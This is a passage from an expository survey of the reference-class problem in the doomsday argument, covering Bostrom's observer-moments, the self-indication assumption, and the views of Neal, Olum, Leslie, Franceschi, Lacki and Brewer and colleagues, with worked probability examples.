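In an early draft of his reply to Korb and Oliver, Bostrom gives an example in which the result depends heavily on the choice of reference class. He supposes that the human race will end after either 100 billion births or a million trillion, with roughly equal priors, and that there is good evidence that only people living near the end of the twentieth century will ever think about the doomsday argument. If the class includes all humans, a low birth rank favours the smaller total by ten million to one. If it includes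 only people who think about the argument, it is the same size on both hypotheses and the odds do not change.

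## The reference class since 2002

Bostrom noticed that the choice of reference class seems to matter only when the rival hypotheses imply different numbers of observers, and that these cases also produce the conclusions people find hardest to accept. So he proposed in *Observation Selection Theory*, the tenth chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, that one person could reasonably use different classes at different times.

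### Observer-moments

Bostrom began by sampling observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's life, instead of whole observers. In his example, Mr Amnesiac is the only person who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and cannot remember how long he has been anywhere. At any moment he should be two-thirds confident that he is in Room 1. The exact length of a moment does not matter, as long as all moments are equally long and reasonably short.

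The more important example is Incubator. A machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one man with a black beard and one with a white beard. If the coin lands tails, the machine creates only the man with the black beard. Each man spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, when he can see his beard in a mirror. If each hour counts as one moment, there are four moments on heads and two on tails.

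Suppose a man sees that his beard is black. If all the moments belong to one class, the chance of being at a moment of seeing a black beard is 1 in 4 on heads and 1 in 2 on tails, so his credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. This is a small-scale version of the doomsday shift. The black beard corresponds to an early birth rank, which somebody has on either hypothesis, and the white-bearded man corresponds to the later people who may never exist.

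Bostrom's alternative puts the moments in the dark in one class, the moments of knowing one's beard is black in another, and the moments of knowing it is white in a third. Everyone in the black-beard class sees a black beard however the coin landed. Seeing a black beard then has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses, so the man's credence in heads stays at 1/2.

This seems to conflict with what the man thought in the dark. He should have reasoned then that if his beard was black, the probability of tails was 2/3, and people normally stick to such a judgement when they learn that the condition holds. Leslie's argument about the isolation chamber relies on the same habit. Bostrom replies that the man need not keep his earlier judgement, because he has lost information as well as gained it. He can no longer truly think "this moment is one in the dark".

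That reply leaves a black-bearded man open to a sure loss. In the dark, he would pay 67 pence for a ticket that pays £1 on tails, with a refund if his beard turns out to be white. After seeing that it is black, he would sell the ticket for 50 pence. He loses 17 pence however the coin landed, and he could have foreseen the loss. Bostrom claims only that separate classes are permissible, not that they are required.

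### How narrow and how wide

The narrowest reference class would include only moments that one cannot tell apart from one's present moment. Bostrom rejects this class because it would prevent us from testing theories of a very large universe. We measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 kelvin. Suppose that on one theory this is the true value and a few deluded observers measure 3.1, while on another theory 3.1 is true and a few deluded observers measure 2.7. If the universe is large enough, somebody measures 2.7 on either theory. The narrowest class would contain only people who measured 2.7, whichever theory was true, so our measurement would not favour the first theory.

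Bostrom shows the same fault in a smaller case. Three rooms hold one man each. On the first of two equally probable theories, two of the men have black beards, and on the second only one does. A man who finds his beard is black should raise the probability of the first theory to 2/3. With the narrowest reference class, he would leave it at 1/2, even though both theories imply the same number of people.

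A very wide class has odd consequences too. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2000) describes one, taken from Bostrom. A nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage on Earth but leave survivors. Humanity makes a firm plan to colonise space if, and only if, the star explodes, and colonisation would multiply the total number of people by 1,000. Doomsday reasoning then cuts the odds of an explosion from 9:1 to 9:1,000, a probability of less than 1%, merely because of the plan. It would do so even if the star had already exploded and the effects had not yet reached us. Bostrom reports that Leslie was willing to accept consequences of this kind. Bostrom himself considered them a reason, though not a conclusive one, to use a narrower class.

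Bostrom suspected that some freedom would remain between these limits, just as reasonable people can start from different priors. This resembles Leslie's view, but Leslie expected a doomsday shift from every reasonable class, whereas Bostrom thought that some reasonable classes produce none. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the book's last chapter, he points out that people in the distant future may have different beliefs and concerns, and perhaps minds that run on different hardware. The doomsday argument works only if many of their moments are in our class. A class only slightly wider than the narrowest one solves the problem about measurements, so scientific reasoning does not require us to include those moments.

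The standard calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose again that the prior is 5% for a total of 200 billion people and 95% for 200 trillion, and that the first 200 billion all belong to one's class. The answer then depends on how many of the later 199.8 trillion belong to it:

| Share of the later people in the class | Probability of the small total |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
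| 1% | 37% |
| 10% | 84% |
| All | 98% |

Bostrom thought an argument of this kind was scientifically rigorous only if it worked for any class a reasonable person could choose. The case against our being deluded observers passes this test, but the doomsday argument fails it, and he called it "non-compelling". He allowed that it is stronger against a future with vast numbers of people very similar to us than against one with vast numbers of descendants of any kind. This helps Leslie's version about two-armed humans of roughly present intelligence, but that version is also the least alarming, since such people could disappear by changing into something else.

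### Existence as evidence

The self-indication assumption (SIA) removes the need to choose a reference class. We multiply the prior of each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies, *N*, which cancels the 1/*N* probability of having a particular birth rank. In the standard case, SIA changes the odds of the small total from 1:19 to 1:19,000, and updating on the birth rank returns them to 1:19.

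Neal proves that the size of the class cancels in the same way for any class that includes everyone who could have observed what we have observed. The probability of an early end is therefore 5% whether or not we count the thinking machines. If we count them, SIA multiplies the odds of their existence by a thousand, and our early rank divides those odds by a thousand. If we leave them out, neither factor appears.

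Olum illustrates this with an example in which God tosses a coin and creates ten humans if it lands heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You are one of the humans. Without SIA, your credence in heads should be 99% if the reference class includes chimpanzees and 50% if it doesn't. You would therefore need to know whether chimpanzees are intelligent enough to be included, even though you know you aren't one. With SIA, your credence should be 50% in both cases.

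Whether to accept SIA depends on whether existing is like being picked from a pool. Olum compares two experiments. In the first, an experimenter picks ten people at random from a large pool if a coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. Anyone picked should think tails a hundred times more probable than heads. In the second, the experimenter has decided to include you however the coin lands, so being included is no evidence about the coin. Olum thinks existence resembles the first experiment, because the experimenter could not have made the same decision about everyone. If heads produces only ten people, at most ten could have been guaranteed a place.

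Leslie rejects the pool because merely possible people never find that they exist, the same reason he gave when discussing God's single coin toss. Bostrom argues similarly in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that we could never have discovered that we did not exist.

Olum reports another of Leslie's arguments against SIA, about a theory that planets form only around stars at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy. The Sun is at about that distance, which looks like good evidence for the theory. If 1% of stars are at that distance, and a rival theory says that all stars have planets, SIA first favours the rival by 100 to 1 because the rival implies more observers. The Sun's position then only brings the odds back to even. Leslie thinks this shows that SIA is wrong. Olum admits that the result is counterintuitive but accepts it, and adds that the Sun's position still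 raises the probability of the theory from about 1% to 50%.

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between two equally plausible theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more probable. Olum agrees with the philosopher if the theories really were equally plausible before anyone considered the number of observers, but suggests that perhaps we should give theories of enormous universes lower priors in proportion to their size. Neal thinks preferring the theory with more observers may well be justified if the theories agree about the size of the universe but differ about how densely observers occupy it. If they differ about the size, he thinks nobody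 can draw a clear conclusion from the example.

### Conditioning on everything one knows

Neal's own method, full non-indexical conditioning, needs neither SIA nor a reference class. We use everything we remember, however trivial, but only as evidence that somebody with these memories exists. We leave out indexical facts, such as the fact that I am that person.

He illustrates the method with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, each number being equally probable at first. You are a subject, and you toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you considered only that some subject got this sequence, the probability of 20 subjects would be 6.9% and that of one subject 0.9%, because somebody in a larger group is more likely to get it. But you also know your age, your taste in music and your opinion of rice pudding. The chance that a subject with all these characteristics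 exists and gets this sequence is tiny, and it grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of subjects. The probabilities therefore become 9.5% for 20 subjects and 0.5% for one. You would get the same probabilities by treating your own recruitment as evidence, and the particular sequence no longer affects them.

In the doomsday case, your memories include your birth rank. Only one person can be the 60 billionth human, and the chance that this person has the rest of your memories is the same whether 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live. The prior therefore stays at 5%.

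Neal's method works less well if the universe is so large that it probably contains another person with exactly your memories. Almost any theory would then predict that somebody has those memories, so they would no longer be useful evidence. Bostrom's narrowest reference class has the same problem. Neal estimates that there are about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of human memories, so a duplicate is unlikely unless the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see, but cosmologists take infinite universes seriously. His method also favours theories with more observers, which gives anyone who finds the Presumptuous Philosopher absurd a reason to reject it.

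Neal has another argument against a free choice of class, which does not depend on his own method. He imagines pairs of companions who share all their evidence. Suppose there are 100 humans and either 100 or 10 aliens, with even odds, and each alien has one human companion. A human who has a companion and counts only humans will reason that having one was certain if there are 100 aliens and had a 1 in 10 chance if there are 10, and so will be 91% sure there are 100. The alien companion, who counts only aliens, was certain to have a companion either way and so will stay at 50%.

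If they both count humans and aliens together, they agree on 85%. Without SIA, companions are sure to agree only if they use the same reference class and it includes them both. The human and the alien both want to know how many aliens there are, so Leslie could not reply that they have asked different questions.

### Franceschi and Leslie, 2008 to 2010

Franceschi kept the choice of class but argued in 2009 that different classes call for different models. In his version of the urn, red balls represent our present subspecies and green balls a more advanced one that may succeed it. The number of red balls may already be fixed, while somebody may still add green ones after the draw. In that case, drawing a low-numbered red ball is evidence that there are few red balls, but not that there are few balls in total. We could then expect people like us to die out fairly soon without becoming more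 pessimistic about our successors.

Franceschi assigns a probability of 1/2 to the number of people like us being already fixed, and 1/2 to successors appearing. He regards only one of the four combinations as frightening, a fixed number with no successors, so he gives a frightening doomsday a probability of at most 1/4. This figure is not very convincing, because it comes from treating the four cases as equally probable and not from evidence about the dangers. The fixed number could also be large, in which case people like us would not die out soon.

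Leslie's later papers qualify the doomsday argument for other reasons. His 2007 book defends an infinitely long afterlife, among other kinds of immortality. The doomsday argument seems to count against this, since we would now be at the start of an endless series of experiences. Leslie (2008), in *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument*, suggests two replies. One is his earlier reservation about an indeterministic world. The other is that such reasoning may break down for an infinite series. The difficulty is that equal, non-zero probabilities for infinitely many positions cannot add up to one.

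Leslie (2010), in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, returned to the more usual question of whether humans will soon die out. If humans spread across the galaxy, perhaps only one in 100,000 of them would have lived as early as we do, but if they died out soon, about one in ten would have been our contemporaries. He acknowledged that it is "controversial" how to apply the principle that we should not needlessly treat our position as extraordinary, but concluded that the chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high".

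His two shares differ by a factor of 10,000, which would reduce a 99% prior probability of colonisation to about 1%. His 1996 estimates imply a factor of 13, which would reduce the same prior only to 88%. The conclusion therefore depends on how much indeterminism reduces the shift and, as Bostrom had pointed out, on whether the colonists belong to our reference class. In the abstracts of these two papers, Leslie neither withdraws nor revises his view that the class is largely a matter of choice.

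### Work since 2020

In *The Noonday Argument*, the astronomer Brian Lacki (2021) argues against the widest class, that of all observers. He points out that if we regard ourselves as random members of it, every hypothesis loses probability in proportion to the number of distinguishable observers it implies. Taken to its conclusion, this leads to solipsism, the belief that one is the only conscious being. Even short of solipsism, the probability can fall by a factor of more than 10 to the power of 40. If we discovered a civilisation that filled the galaxy, we would have to conclude that scientists had faked the data, since even a one in a billion chance of a hoax would be far more probable than such a civilisation.

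Lacki proposes replacing the fixed reference class with weights on the positions we might occupy. We use detailed physical models to calculate how probable each theory is from each position. Facts about who we are and when we live affect only the weights, which change as we learn more about where we are. On this approach, an outsider who sampled human history could make a valid doomsday inference, but people cannot validly apply the argument to themselves.

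Researchers studying how common life is in the universe also have to choose a reference class. *Beyond Mediocrity* (2023) suggests there is, at first sight, little hope of defining one objectively, because we could count the intelligent species in the galaxy or start from the larger number of inhabited planets.

Brewer and colleagues disagree with both Neal and Lacki. They multiply Neal's probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability that you are this person and not another member of the reference class. They add this factor because Neal's method gives very strong conclusions from very little evidence. With priors spread over many orders of magnitude, a prisoner who had never left her cell could be 99.9% sure from her existence alone that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. With the extra factor, her existence counts only against theories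 on which there would probably be no observers.

The extra factor also brings back the doomsday shift, because it equals 1/*N* in a history of *N* people. It makes solipsism the hypothesis that best fits the evidence of one's own existence. Lacki sees this result as a refutation, but Brewer and colleagues treat it as weak evidence for solipsism that a reasonable prior can outweigh.

They still have to choose a class, but they claim that any large enough class will do, and they apply this claim to human evolution. Someone could do one doomsday calculation for *Homo sapiens* and another for the whole genus *Homo*. If *Homo sapiens* is a fixed share of the genus, the likelihoods in the two calculations differ only by a constant, which does not affect the conclusion about the genus.

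But the share is not always fixed. Suppose again that there will be either 200 billion humans and no thinking machines, or the same humans and 199.8 trillion machines, and that the first has a prior probability of 5%. Suppose also that a quadrillion beings live on other planets in either case. If we count only humans and machines, the probability that the machines will never exist rises to 98%, as before. If we also count the beings on other planets, it rises only to 6%. Both classes include everyone the question is about. We could make the two answers agree by adjusting the prior, as with the people who know about DNA, but we would first have to settle on the larger class.
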